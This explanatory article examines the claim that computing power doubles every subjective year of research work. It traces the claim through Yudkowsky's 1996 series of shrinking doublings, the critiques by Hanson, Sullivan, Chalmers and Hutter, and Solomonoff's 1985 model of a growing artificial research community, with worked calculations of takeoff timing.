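# Computing power doubling every subjective year of work: what the phrase means and how takeoff arguments use it

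## What subjective time is, and what the doubling claim says

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a mind does. People rarely need the idea in daily life because human brains all run at about the same speed. But a program that thought as well as a researcher and ten times as fast would do a year's thinking in about five weeks, and those five weeks would count as one subjective year.

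Several forecasts of very fast AI progress combine the idea of subjective time with the claim that computing power doubles after a fixed number of subjective years of research, regardless of how much calendar time passes. If the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve, each doubling speeds them up, so the next one takes less calendar time. The forecasts concern takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People disagree about whether takeoff would last decades or weeks.

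Versions of the argument go back to 1985. The best-known wording is from 1996, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, now a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. He wrote that computing power doubles every two subjective years of work. His 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* uses eighteen subjective months "or whatever". Because the number varies between versions, D here stands for the number of subjective years of work that one doubling takes.

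### The speed-up factor

Calendar time, which some authors call sidereal or objective time, is the time ordinary clocks show outside the computer. The speed-up factor is the ratio of subjective time to calendar time, so a mind with a factor of 50 does fifty years of thinking in one calendar year. A subjective year takes one calendar year divided by the factor.

Yudkowsky's favourite example is a speedup of one million times. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at that speed a year of thinking takes a little over 31 seconds. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calculated that the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing would pass in 20.9 hours. In a chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) equated one calendar week with 19,500 subjective years, though the division gives about 19,200.

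| Speed-up factor | Calendar time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one calendar week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a human) | 1 year | 1 week |
| 50 | about 7 days | just under 1 year |
| 1,000 | about 9 hours | about 19 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 31 seconds | about 19,000 years |

The figure of a million comes from comparing brains with physical limits. Neurons fire between 2 and 200 times a second, and their signals travel at 1 to 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each neural operation also gives off about a million times more heat than thermodynamics requires. Yudkowsky inferred that physics allows thought at least a million times faster than ours, as long as it does not have to wait for anything in the outside world. His argument gives no reason to expect that engineers will build a machine that fast soon, or that anyone could afford to run it.

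The bottom of the scale, a human at normal speed, is harder to measure than the table suggests. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits of information a second. The game of Twenty Questions illustrates the estimate. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from about a million, and a player thinks of the item in a few seconds, so the thinking runs at 10 bits a second or less. A pocket calculator easily exceeds that rate but can't do research, so forecasters measure speed by task, asking how long a competent person would have needed to do the same work. By this measure, one machine has many speed-up factors, enormous for multiplication and perhaps below one for planning an experiment. A forecast about chips needs the factor for chip research as a whole, including the slow parts.

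### Work done and felt duration

The word "subjective" can mislead, because it also describes how long a stretch of time feels. According to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2017), clock minutes are all equal, but the "density" of experience within them varies. Combat is dense because so much is happening. Solitary confinement can be just as dense even though almost nothing happens, because the prisoner fills the time with thoughts about himself and his situation.

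Philosophers disagree about whether an hour of pain counts for more in a digital mind that runs fast than in a human. *The subject in subjective time* presents the case that it does, because subjective time better captures how much experience happens to someone and so is the right measure for adding up wellbeing. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Welfare and felt duration* that felt duration does not in itself change how much a pleasure or pain contributes to a life, and he rejects a popular thought experiment about digital copies of experiences that seems to show otherwise.

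None of this is relevant to the doubling claim, which is about work. That is fairly clear from the 1996 text, where Yudkowsky first writes "every two years", then "every two years of work", and only then "subjective years" (copied on Papworth's blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, 2005).

The argument does not require the machine to have experiences. If two programs produced the same chip designs on the same dates, but only one of them had experiences, the factory would build the same chips in both cases and the next doubling would fall on the same day. A person can therefore accept or reject the forecast whatever they believe about machine consciousness.

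The difference between subjective time and subjective time spent working does matter to the forecast, because D counts years of work. In a joking footnote, Yudkowsky has a superintelligence complain of waiting twenty thousand subjective years for a delivery of proteins. A fast mind waiting for a parcel, a furnace or a telescope goes through subjective years without getting anything done.

### One fast mind or many copies

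A faster machine raises software's serial speed, the rate at which one mind takes one step of thought after another. More machines allow more copies of the same program to work side by side. Both add researcher-years (one researcher-year is a year of work by one human-equivalent researcher), but speed and copies are not interchangeable.

Suppose a project needs ten researcher-years, and four of those consist of steps that each depend on the previous one. One mind with a speed-up factor of ten finishes in one calendar year. Ten minds at normal speed need about 4.6 years, because they can split the other six researcher-years and finish them in about seven months, but they have to do the four dependent years in order. Adding a thousand more minds would reduce the total to about four years, the minimum at normal speed.

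Yudkowsky calls this quality "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and whoever invented the transistor had to wait for someone else to discover electricity. He thinks research is full of such chains, so ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, though both add up to ten thousand researcher-years. Part of his evidence comes from the chip maker Intel, which spent about 17% of its sales on research. Intel could, with some difficulty, have doubled its staff to try to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast. It did not, which suggests that it expected its best discoveries to build on ones it had yet to make. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, pointed out that Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries by people outside the company.

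Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a "World Team". More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, a typical move drew about five thousand votes, and four young chess stars coordinated the team. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Having so many players helped, since the team played far better than its strongest members would have alone, but it wasn't enough to win. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum during the game, and that this substantially weakens the example.

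It is unclear how far either case applies to AI. Human teams waste effort in ways that copies of a program might avoid. Copies start with the same skills and might share more than words, whereas five thousand chess players cannot load the best player's skill into the others and have to explain their ideas in words. Yudkowsky attributes much of the poor return on extra scientists to bureaucracy and habit, though he admits that the sociology of science is not his field. But for any kind of mind, some steps must still wait for the results of earlier ones. A law that counts researcher-years the same whether they come from faster thinking or from more researchers will therefore overstate what copies can do.

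### A subjective year for a language model

The arguments of the 1980s and 1990s were about something like a person whose mind runs fast. The AI systems that now do research work are mostly language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A subjective year has to be defined carefully for these models.

An AI's thinking speed is better estimated from the time its matrix multiplications take than from its chip's clock rate, as *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains. A graphics chip of the kind that runs these models ticks about a billion times a second and a synapse fires at most a hundred times or so, but a single tick accomplishes almost nothing, so the ratio of ten million or more doesn't measure how much faster the AI thinks. On Nvidia's A100 chip, one matrix multiplication takes about 100 microseconds if it is to make good use of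 the hardware. A typical large model has around a hundred layers with at least two such multiplications each, and every layer needs the output of the one before. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds per token, which is 50 tokens a second. The chip can serve many requests in the same 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't speed up any single train of thought.

Fifty tokens is perhaps twenty words. A fast typist manages about one word a second, so the model produced text some twenty times as fast, far short of ten million times. These figures are for hardware from a few years ago, when Nvidia's H100 was the newest chip, and they are not an upper limit. An engineer replying to the essay argued that chips with a dedicated circuit for every connection in the model could run it about a million times faster than a brain, though this would take a great deal of silicon.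 Someone responded that a device that large would need a slower clock to give signals time to cross it, but the exchange did not settle the matter.

Writing speed also differs from research speed. A program that writes twenty times as fast as a person but has to throw away most of the result does less than twenty people's work.

A language model runs in sessions. Each starts from text that a user or another program supplies, and what the model works out is lost at the end unless something saves it. Usually no single mind lives through a whole "subjective year", so the year has to be put together from shorter pieces, in one of two ways.

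Suppose a model does 250 tasks in an hour each, and each task would take a skilled person one working day. Together the tasks make up roughly a working year. If all 250 sessions run at once, the model does a researcher-year of work in an hour, but the longest chain of dependent thought is only one working day long. If each session instead starts from the notes of the last, the work takes 250 hours, a little over ten days, and the chain is a full working year long. Only the second arrangement resembles what Yudkowsky had in mind in 1996. The first relies on running many copies at once, so it is subject to everything that limits copies.

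Recent forecasts tend to describe research labour in aggregate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, forecasts that AI able to substitute for human research labour would compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. This would not require any one model to think for decades, as long as enough of the work can be divided into pieces.

### What is doubling

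"Computing power" is also ambiguous, usually because of Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that chip makers were doubling the number of transistors (the small switches that do a chip's work) in a given area at a steady pace. People usually quote the pace as eighteen months or two years. The law describes a pattern in one industry's achievements, with no physical principle behind it, and strictly speaking it is about the number of transistors, not speed.

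Similar trends hold for operations per second, operations per dollar and disk space per dollar, with doubling times that Yudkowsky puts at twelve months to three years. The trend in serial processor speed, which is closest to his original wording, broke down in 2004, but transistor density was still following its trend when he wrote in 2013.

Which quantity doubles matters a good deal to a researcher who runs on the chips. Doubling chip speed halves the time every program takes, so the speed-up factor doubles too. If computation per dollar doubles instead, the same budget buys twice as many chips, which most obviously means twice as many copies of the researcher. The extra chips can also make a single mind faster, but only if its thinking divides into parts that different chips can handle at once. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky assumes that it does, because human brains already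 do many things in parallel. That assumption fails for steps that must be done in order, such as the two hundred multiplications in a row.

Software offers a third route. Programmers who find a way to get the same result from half the computation double the useful work per unit of computation without changing the hardware. Many forecasters now multiply this efficiency by the amount of physical computation and call the product effective compute. An argument that starts with chip speed and ends with effective compute uses two different quantities, and evidence about one does not automatically support claims about the other.

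### The claim as a law

Written as a formula, the doubling claim is

C = C₀ × 2^(y/D)

where C is computing power, C₀ is its level at the start, and y is the number of subjective years that the researchers have worked since then. Each time y grows by D, computing power doubles. The familiar version of Moore's law has the same form, with calendar years t in place of y and a doubling time T in place of D.

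The record of Moore's law is no evidence for the subjective version over the calendar version, because humans did the research. Human brains run at constant speed, so human researchers go through one subjective year in each calendar year, and y and t are the same number. With a doubling time of eighteen months, both laws give ten doublings in fifteen years, or about thousandfold growth. *Sustained Strong Recursion* acknowledges that the direct observations fit either hypothesis equally well.

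The two laws imply different doubling times when the researchers speed up. If the speed-up factor is a constant 50 and D stays at eighteen months, the next doubling still takes eighteen months under the calendar law, but a fiftieth of that, about eleven days, under the subjective law.

The argument for the subjective law is therefore that chips improve because engineers work on them, not because calendar time passes. Yudkowsky recalls making this point in about 2001 to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasts that extend Moore's law far into the future. Kurzweil's charts showed the same steady trend continuing past the point where computers would be a billion times as powerful as a brain, and Yudkowsky asked why such minds would keep to the old schedule. Kurzweil, answering on the spot, seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at exactly the rate at which the minds got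 better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. As an extreme case, he imagined researchers who thought a million times faster than we do. Under the calendar law, they would work for one and a half million subjective years on the next generation of chips.

This is persuasive against the calendar law but much weaker as support for a constant D. It is close to common sense that faster engineers would produce chips sooner, but the formula also requires every doubling, from the first to the hundredth, to take the same amount of thinking. Yudkowsky grants that nobody has measured the underlying difficulty of chip design. He even raises the possibility that Intel adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations of Moore's law. In that case, the smooth curve would partly reflect the company's target, and the difficulty of each step could have been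 quite uneven.

The formula also rests on large unstated assumptions about everything other than thought. Its y is the time that a whole research community lives through, and that community has had laboratories, factories and a growing staff. Yudkowsky's 2008 version has researchers "thinking, and experimenting and building", and he supposes that their instruments and robotic hands speed up along with their minds. If only the thinking gets faster, part of each doubling still takes as much calendar time as before. If half of the original eighteen months is spent waiting for equipment, even an infinitely fast thinker would need nine months for each doubling.

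A constant speed-up does not produce runaway growth. Researchers who always think fifty times as fast as humans would keep doubling computing power every eleven days. This is the same kind of steady growth as before, with a shorter doubling time. The doubling time shrinks only if the speed-up increases as the researchers produce more computing power, as Yudkowsky assumed in 1996.

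## Yudkowsky's 1996 series of shrinking doublings

Yudkowsky's argument is a calculation about computing speed, a few lines long, that opens his essay "Staring into the Singularity". He announced the essay on 18 November 1996 to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). The singularity of the title is a point at which progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after it. Most of the essay is about how incomprehensible smarter minds would be to us.

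### From calendar years to subjective years

The passage states the same pattern in three ways. The first is that computing speed doubles every two years, which describes a trend without explaining why computers improve.

The second wording, "every two years of work", makes each doubling depend on the work done to produce it. If every chip engineer went on strike for a year, the next doubling would come a year late. But the phrase does not specify whose work counts, and it assumes that two years of work by a whole industry will always be enough for one more doubling.

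The third wording, "two subjective years of work", measures time as the worker experiences it, so using it means assuming that everything else the job needs speeds up along with the thinking.

Yudkowsky then writes that two years after AIs "reach human equivalence, their speed doubles". This assumes that the AIs run on the chips they are improving, move to each new generation as soon as it exists, and match the human chip industry as a whole. A single program as good as one engineer would add only one engineer to the industry, and the next doubling would arrive almost exactly on schedule.

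An earlier version of the argument went straight from "every two years" to "every two subjective years", without the words "of work". The economist Robin Hanson quoted that version in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996), the day before Yudkowsky announced the essay, and replied that this step needed "a bit more detailed argument". He also objected that computer power is not the same as smartness. Adding "of work" suggests why faster researchers might beat the old schedule, but not why D should stay constant.

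### Adding up the doublings

Once the AIs take over, the first doubling takes two calendar years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 calendar years.

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum, because each term covers half of the distance still left to four. For any number of subjective years per doubling, D, the total is

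D × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 2D.

The limit point (the date at which the calculated speed becomes infinite) is two calendar years away if a doubling takes one subjective year, and three if it takes eighteen subjective months. The calculation assumes that the AIs' speed jumps at the end of each doubling. If their speed rose smoothly, the limit would come somewhat sooner.

Nearly all of the growth happens at the very end, as these figures for D = 2 show.

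| Calendar time left before the limit | Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Subjective years worked so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 4 times | 4 |
| 1 month | 5 | 32 times | about 11 |
| 1 day | 10 | about 1,000 times | about 21 |
| 1 hour | 15 | about 33,000 times | about 30 |
| 1 second | 26 | about 67 million times | about 54 |

With a month to go, the AIs have completed only five doublings, as many as the ordinary Moore's law produces in ten years. The remaining doublings, infinitely many, all finish in the last month. The millionfold speed-up Yudkowsky often uses as an example comes about two minutes before the end. If D is one year, each row has one doubling fewer.

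The right-hand column makes the argument look less outlandish. The infinity at the end is impossible, but almost everything before it requires only that researchers keep up Moore's law for another 54 years of their own time. When Yudkowsky wrote about the trend in 2013, transistor density had followed it for 48 years. But the AIs would have to start where the human engineers left off, and the series doesn't account for the possibility that the next half-century of doublings is harder than the last.

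### When the intervals do not halve

The four-year total assumes that each interval is half the one before. If each doubling needs 10% more subjective work than the last, the intervals shrink more slowly, and the series reaches its limit after about 4.4 years. If each needs 50% more, the limit comes after eight years. If each needs twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two calendar years, as it did when humans did the research, and there is no limit point. Kurzweil seemed to suggest this last possibility when Yudkowsky questioned his charts.

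If each doubling also includes a fixed delay that faster thinking cannot shorten, computing power no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but progress still becomes very fast unless the delay is long. For example, if building the chips adds one calendar month to every doubling, the first ten doublings take four years and ten months, compared with twenty years under the calendar law, and computing power then grows about four-thousandfold each year. If the delay is nine months, the first ten doublings take eleven and a half years.

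### The year 2021

The essay also gives a date. In Papworth's 2005 copy of the passage, Yudkowsky tells readers to take current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the human brain's raw processing power, and says that "the numbers match in: 2021". He gives no figures for these inputs in the passage.

It is unclear what was supposed to happen in 2021. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes it as the date of the singularity. Read literally, though, 2021 is the year a computer becomes as powerful as a brain, which would start the series and put its limit four years later, in 2025. It is also uncertain whether the original essay included the date, because a commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a list posted on the forum LessWrong, could find no version older than one updated in 2000.

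Another passage of the essay gives a different date. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that computers would reach human equivalence around 2035 "at the old rate of progress". The fourteen years between the two dates imply that the inputs differ by a factor of about 130 if computing power doubles every two years, or about 650 if it doubles every eighteen months. Either factor is small compared with the range of guesses about the brain's processing power. Dates for human equivalence calculated this way are therefore likely to be off by a decade or more because of the brain estimate alone.

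Chalmers's more basic objection was that hardware trends are a poor guide to dates because the main obstacle to AI was software, and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. AIs had not taken over chip research by the end of 2021. This counts against using hardware trends to predict when AI researchers will arrive, but it is no evidence about how fast computers would improve once they did.

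Yudkowsky explained this distinction as early as 2001. Charles Hixson, a member of the Extropians list, had reread the essay and started the series in March 2001 with a doubling time of eighteen months. He calculated that the curve would go vertical in March 2004, which was correct arithmetic because the series adds up to twice its first term, or three years. But Yudkowsky replied in *Re: The Dazzle Effect* (2001) that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that even as a metaphor it would start only when human-equivalent AI researchers were running on existing chips.

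Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky's later work endorses neither the 2021 estimate nor the argument from hardware trends. He did keep the idea that improvements can lead to further improvements. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asks what returns a mind gets from reinvesting its abilities in improving itself. This question leaves open whether the returns are large enough for runaway growth.

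### Is the series a lower bound?

Yudkowsky had given up the series as a literal forecast by September 1998, when Hanson criticised it on the same mailing list. Hanson called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but he could not tell what was supposed to drive the doublings. If it was the thinking of all humanity, the model fit history poorly, because the human population grew for a very long time while computers did not improve at all. If it was the thinking of hardware researchers, doubling their number should double the rate of progress, and Hanson did not think anyone would expect that if it were tried the following year. He also doubted that putting lots of people to work on computers in 1700 would have achieved much.

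These objections are stronger against adding researchers than against speeding them up. A crowd of researchers in 1700 could not have divided up discoveries that depended on one another, but a small group thinking a thousand times as fast could have made them in order, given instruments that kept pace. Hanson's examples therefore don't refute the strictest form of the 1996 series, in which every chip improvement makes each researcher faster. They are much stronger against versions in which cheaper chips make it possible to run more copies of the researchers.

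Damien Sullivan (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, challenged Yudkowsky's starting assumption that Moore's law was the achievement of "constant, unenhanced minds". Sullivan pointed out that chip designers already used programs to lay out circuits and to simulate a chip before anyone built it, so each generation of chips was helping to design the next.

This causes a problem for a constant D. As chips improved, human designers' tools got faster while their thinking stayed at the same speed. A simulation that once took a month might later take an hour. AI designers would not gain this advantage, because their thinking would speed up along with their tools. A simulation that took them a subjective month would still take a subjective month. If better tools helped humans keep Moore's law going, then AIs without that growing advantage would need more subjective years for each doubling than humans did.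 How many more depends on how much of the work the tools did, which Sullivan does not estimate in the message.

In *Re: Singularity*, a reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback and that it did not describe a plausible situation. He conceded that nothing justified extending the eighteen-month doubling time forever, or assuming that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as humans. But he still thought the series was useful as a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), quantum computing and any gain in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to make progress faster.

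His own estimates were much shorter than four years. In the same message he estimated that the singularity would come between one hour and one year after the first AI to exceed human ability. By 2001 he expected a couple of weeks, because a human-equivalent AI could improve its own software and take over more hardware. He admitted in 1998 that he knew nanotechnology and quantum computing only as "the good amateur" does, and he relied on the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler for the claim that very fast machines were possible.

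In a further *Re: Singularity*, Hanson (1998) did not accept the series as a lower bound. He replied that it might be far too optimistic in other respects, and that Yudkowsky would have to answer those criticisms before anyone could treat it as the least that should be expected. Hanson seems clearly right about this, because a scenario gives a minimum only if everything it leaves out would make progress faster. The 1996 series leaves out smarter designers, who would speed up progress, but it also leaves out harder problems and slow factories, which would not. Without an estimate of the relative sizes of these effects, we can't tell whether four years is too long or too short.

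### Chalmers on speed and intelligence

In his 2010 article, Chalmers called the kind of runaway Yudkowsky had described a "speed explosion" and credited the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with setting out the argument in 1985. He distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

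According to Chalmers, a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. The 1996 series is only a speed explosion, in which the AIs become millions of times faster but no more intelligent. An intelligence explosion alone could occur if each machine took two calendar years to design a successor 10% more intelligent. Intelligence would keep compounding, but with no limit point, and a twelvefold increase would take about 52 years.

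Chalmers then combined growth in speed with growth in intelligence. In his scenario, a machine can produce another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent within two subjective years, and its successors can always do the same. Infinitely many generations then fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level.

The four years come entirely from the doubling of speed. The date would be the same with 1% in place of 10%, because in this example the extra intelligence does not shorten the two subjective years. The increase in intelligence also comes late. A month before the limit, the machines are about 1.6 times as intelligent as at the start, and a second before it, about twelve times. If smarter machines also needed less thinking time per generation, the limit would come sooner, as Yudkowsky expected. These multiples make sense only if intelligence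 can be measured on a scale where one machine can be 10% more intelligent than another. Chalmers assumed such a scale for simplicity and acknowledged that people might reject it.

Yudkowsky did not believe the series would actually reach infinity. If current physics is right, or if energy is finite, machines cannot keep producing faster successors forever. But he thought human brains were probably nowhere near the physical limits, so the two explosions might still take machines far beyond human ability in a relatively short time.

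Yudkowsky's timing is about right even if there is a ceiling on speed, provided the doublings continue as before until they reach it. If the first doubling takes D years, the first N doublings take 2D × (1 − 1/2^N) calendar years, which is close to 2D for any sizeable N. With D at two years, machines limited to a thousand times human speed would reach that limit about a day and a half before the four years are up. Machines limited to a million times human speed would reach theirs about two minutes before. A distant physical limit therefore determines the machines' final speed but has little effect on when they reach it.

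If each doubling became harder as the limit approached, the intervals would stop halving long before the machines reached it. Chalmers's main argument does not depend on the intervals continuing to halve. He used "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, with or without a speed explosion, and allowed decades for machines to go from slightly above human level to far above it.

### Who would notice

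Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who had commented on Chalmers's article, asked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) what a speed explosion would look like to its participants. If a whole society of programs speeds up together, its members cannot detect the change by looking at one another, only by seeing the outside world slow down.

Measuring the 1996 series in subjective years mostly redescribes the same events, with the same chips arriving on the same calendar dates. The AIs never experience an explosion, because by their own clocks computing power doubles every two years for as long as the doublings last. One second before the series ends, they have worked for only about 54 years. People outside see the same 26 doublings happen within four years. Humans live by calendar time, so the steady subjective pace should not reassure them.

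Hutter's question does, however, raise the issue of what the society needs from outside, since its programs run on physical chips that somebody has to make. Suppose the factory, working at its normal pace, takes a month to deliver a new generation of chips. To programs running a thousand times as fast as a human, that month lasts 83 subjective years. Moore's law would seem to them to have almost stopped, while people outside would see computing power doubling about once a month. To keep to two subjective years per doubling at that speed, the factory would have to deliver in less than eighteen hours.

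## Solomonoff's 1985 model of a growing research community

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) derived a limit point from growth in the number of researchers. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed budget buys more artificial computer scientists each year, and they make computing cheaper still. Chalmers credited Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, but Solomonoff's equations don't require any machine to think faster.

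Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI got its name and is best known for a mathematical theory of prediction that he published in 1960. His wife, Grace Solomonoff (2020), in *Events Foreseen*, describes the 1985 paper's "Infinity Point" as an early version of the singularity. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls the paper arguably the first formal mathematical model of a singularity.

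### From one machine to a community

The paper lists milestones from A, the Dartmouth meeting, to G, and the model concerns the last three. Milestone E is a machine with roughly a human's ability to solve problems in the fields it was designed for, presumably mathematics, science and industry. At Milestone F, machines have about the capacity of the whole computer science community, and at Milestone G they have many times that.

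Getting from E to F mainly requires buying hardware, because the first machine is expensive to train but its memory can be copied into the next one quickly and cheaply. Solomonoff thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computing, and that ten thousand copies of the first machine would come close to matching them. He expected the step from E to F to take little more than ten years, because the cost of the machines would keep halving about every four years and the artificial scientists would help build more of themselves.

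Once the machines match the humans, the community is twice its old size. Solomonoff assumed that it would then make progress twice as fast, so that costs would halve every two years.

### The equations

The model has three quantities:

- c is the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together. It starts at 1, which stands for the human community alone, and the number of humans stays constant.
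- x is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1.
- R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.

The first equation says that the community grows by whatever the budget buys:

dc/dt = Rx

The second says that the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community:

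d ln x/dt = Ac

The constant A sets how fast x grows. Humans alone (c = 1) double x every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173 per year.

To combine the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = Acx and divide it by the first. The x cancels, which leaves dx/dc = Ac/R. Adding this up from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives

x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R)

and putting this value of x into the first equation gives

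dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The model has a limit point because the community's growth is proportional to the square of its size. If growth were proportional to size itself, the community would grow exponentially and stay finite at every date. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, explains that growth proportional to any power of size above one reaches infinity in a finite time. Any positive budget is therefore enough to produce the limit point.

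Solomonoff gave the times to infinity as 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years for R = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and Sandberg repeats these figures. Integrating the equation directly gives times about a tenth of a year shorter, which does not affect the argument. The recalculated times divide into two stages.

| Yearly spending, R | Years until machines match the human community | Further years to the limit | Total |
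|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 15.1 | 6.3 | 21.4 |

Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Money matters mostly in the first stage, before the machines match the humans, and even then human researchers keep lowering the price. A buyer with a hundredth of the money could wait about 27 years for human researchers to bring the price down to a hundredth, so the cut can't delay the limit by more than that. The delay here is only 17 years because the few machines already bought help lower the price. In the second stage, nearly all the growth comes from the falling price, and the stage takes at most about 6.3 years on any budget.

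Much of the growth would happen even without the feedback. If the machines did other useful work but didn't speed up the fall in computing costs, those costs would go on halving every four years. With R at 0.1, the community would still reach a hundred times its original size in about 30 years, compared with just under 11 with the feedback. So even without the limit point, the model predicts a very large artificial workforce, provided the machines exist and their price keeps falling.

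### Solomonoff's dates and doubts

To put dates on the curve, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars. If that price halved ten times over forty years, it would fall to about 100 million dollars, so time zero in the equations would be about 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the limit at about 2036.

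Solomonoff did not expect the community to become infinite. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He instead forecast a community at least a hundred times as large within those 11 years, and called that Milestone G. In the exact solution, the community reaches that size only six weeks before the limit, when it would become infinite, so the lower target is only slightly easier to meet. If the equations broke down a year before the limit, the community would be only about twelve times its original size.

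Sandberg compares such infinities with those in theories of gravity, which show where a theory stops applying but don't make it useless elsewhere. He argues that a growth model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits the past and present than on how it behaves near the infinity.

Solomonoff thought the weakest part of his model was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. They had done so only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then large-scale integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming to cut costs by several more factors of ten. He admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past" that costs would keep falling after that.

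Reaching his own target depends heavily on that faith. By the time the community has grown a hundredfold, a dollar must buy about 8,700 times as much computing as it did in 2025. Combined with the thousandfold improvement before 2025, that is a gain of nearly seven orders of magnitude since 1985. The 8,700-fold improvement takes about thirteen doublings, which must fit into 11 years, and the model assumes that none is harder than the one before.

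After correcting the proofs, Solomonoff added two afterthoughts with opposite effects. The first was that his price for brain-equivalent hardware might be three to ten times too low. If the machines cost that much more at the start, the model reaches its limit roughly four and a half to ten years later on the same budget.

The second was that matching the computer science community might take a much smaller machine than Solomonoff had assumed. He wrote that it is better to have two experts in the same head than in the same room. Two scientists working independently produce about twice as much as one, and more if they communicate well. But they must communicate mostly in words, which carry little information, and neither has much access to the concepts the other thinks with. The parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail. He therefore expected a machine with n times the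 capacity to do much more than n times the science.

This point about communication is reasonable, but he offered no measurement of the gain. The point applies to one large integrated machine, but the ten thousand duplicates in his main argument are separate researchers, who would gain only if they could share their thoughts more fully than people can.

### Four years of a community's work

Solomonoff's second equation is a version of the doubling claim. In it, each doubling of x takes four community-years, meaning four years of work by a community the size of the human research community, whoever does the work. That is 40,000 researcher-years if the community has ten thousand members, or 20,000 if it has five thousand.

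In this form, the equation gives the same result whether researchers think a hundred times as fast or there are a hundred times as many of them. Ten thousand researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as humans supply a million researcher-years in a calendar year, and so do a million researchers thinking at human speed. Either group should double computing power per dollar 25 times a year, or about once every 15 days.

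However, each member of the fast group would have years to think during every doubling, like the AIs in Yudkowsky's 1996 series (in this case four subjective years), while each member of the large group would have only 15 days. If even a tenth of the original four years consists of steps that must be done in sequence, adding people cannot bring a doubling below about five months. The limit point then disappears, and growth settles into a fast but steady exponential.

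The same difficulty affects Solomonoff's picture of life after Milestone G. He listed achievements of the previous hundred years, among them relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, fusion bombs and lasers, and asked readers to imagine all of them in a single year. A hundred times as many researchers probably could not do a century's work in a year, because the laser depended on quantum mechanics and the fusion bomb needed a fission bomb to set it off.

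Adding researchers has the practical advantage that nobody has to invent a faster mind. Once one artificial researcher exists, its owner can make more by buying ordinary hardware. But in Solomonoff's model, unlike the 1996 series, a fall in hardware prices only makes the next purchase larger and does not improve the machines already at work. The model therefore makes the need for continued spending explicit, although it leaves out electricity, repairs and the time it takes to build factories.

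### Forty years later

Computing became cheaper much faster than Solomonoff assumed. The Cray X-MP, the world's fastest computer from 1983 to 1985, cost about $15 million and could do 800 million arithmetic operations a second. Based on estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, by the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips was buying roughly a billion times as much computation as a dollar spent on the Cray, after adjusting for inflation. That is about thirty doublings, one every year and a half or slightly less, whereas Solomonoff's rule would have given ten.

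The comparison overstates the improvement because modern chips do less precise arithmetic and Epoch AI's prices leave out the rest of the computer. Even if it overstates the improvement a hundredfold, the doubling time is still under two years. A faster fall in the price of computing is also compatible with Solomonoff's second equation, because he held the size of the human community constant and it grew over those forty years.

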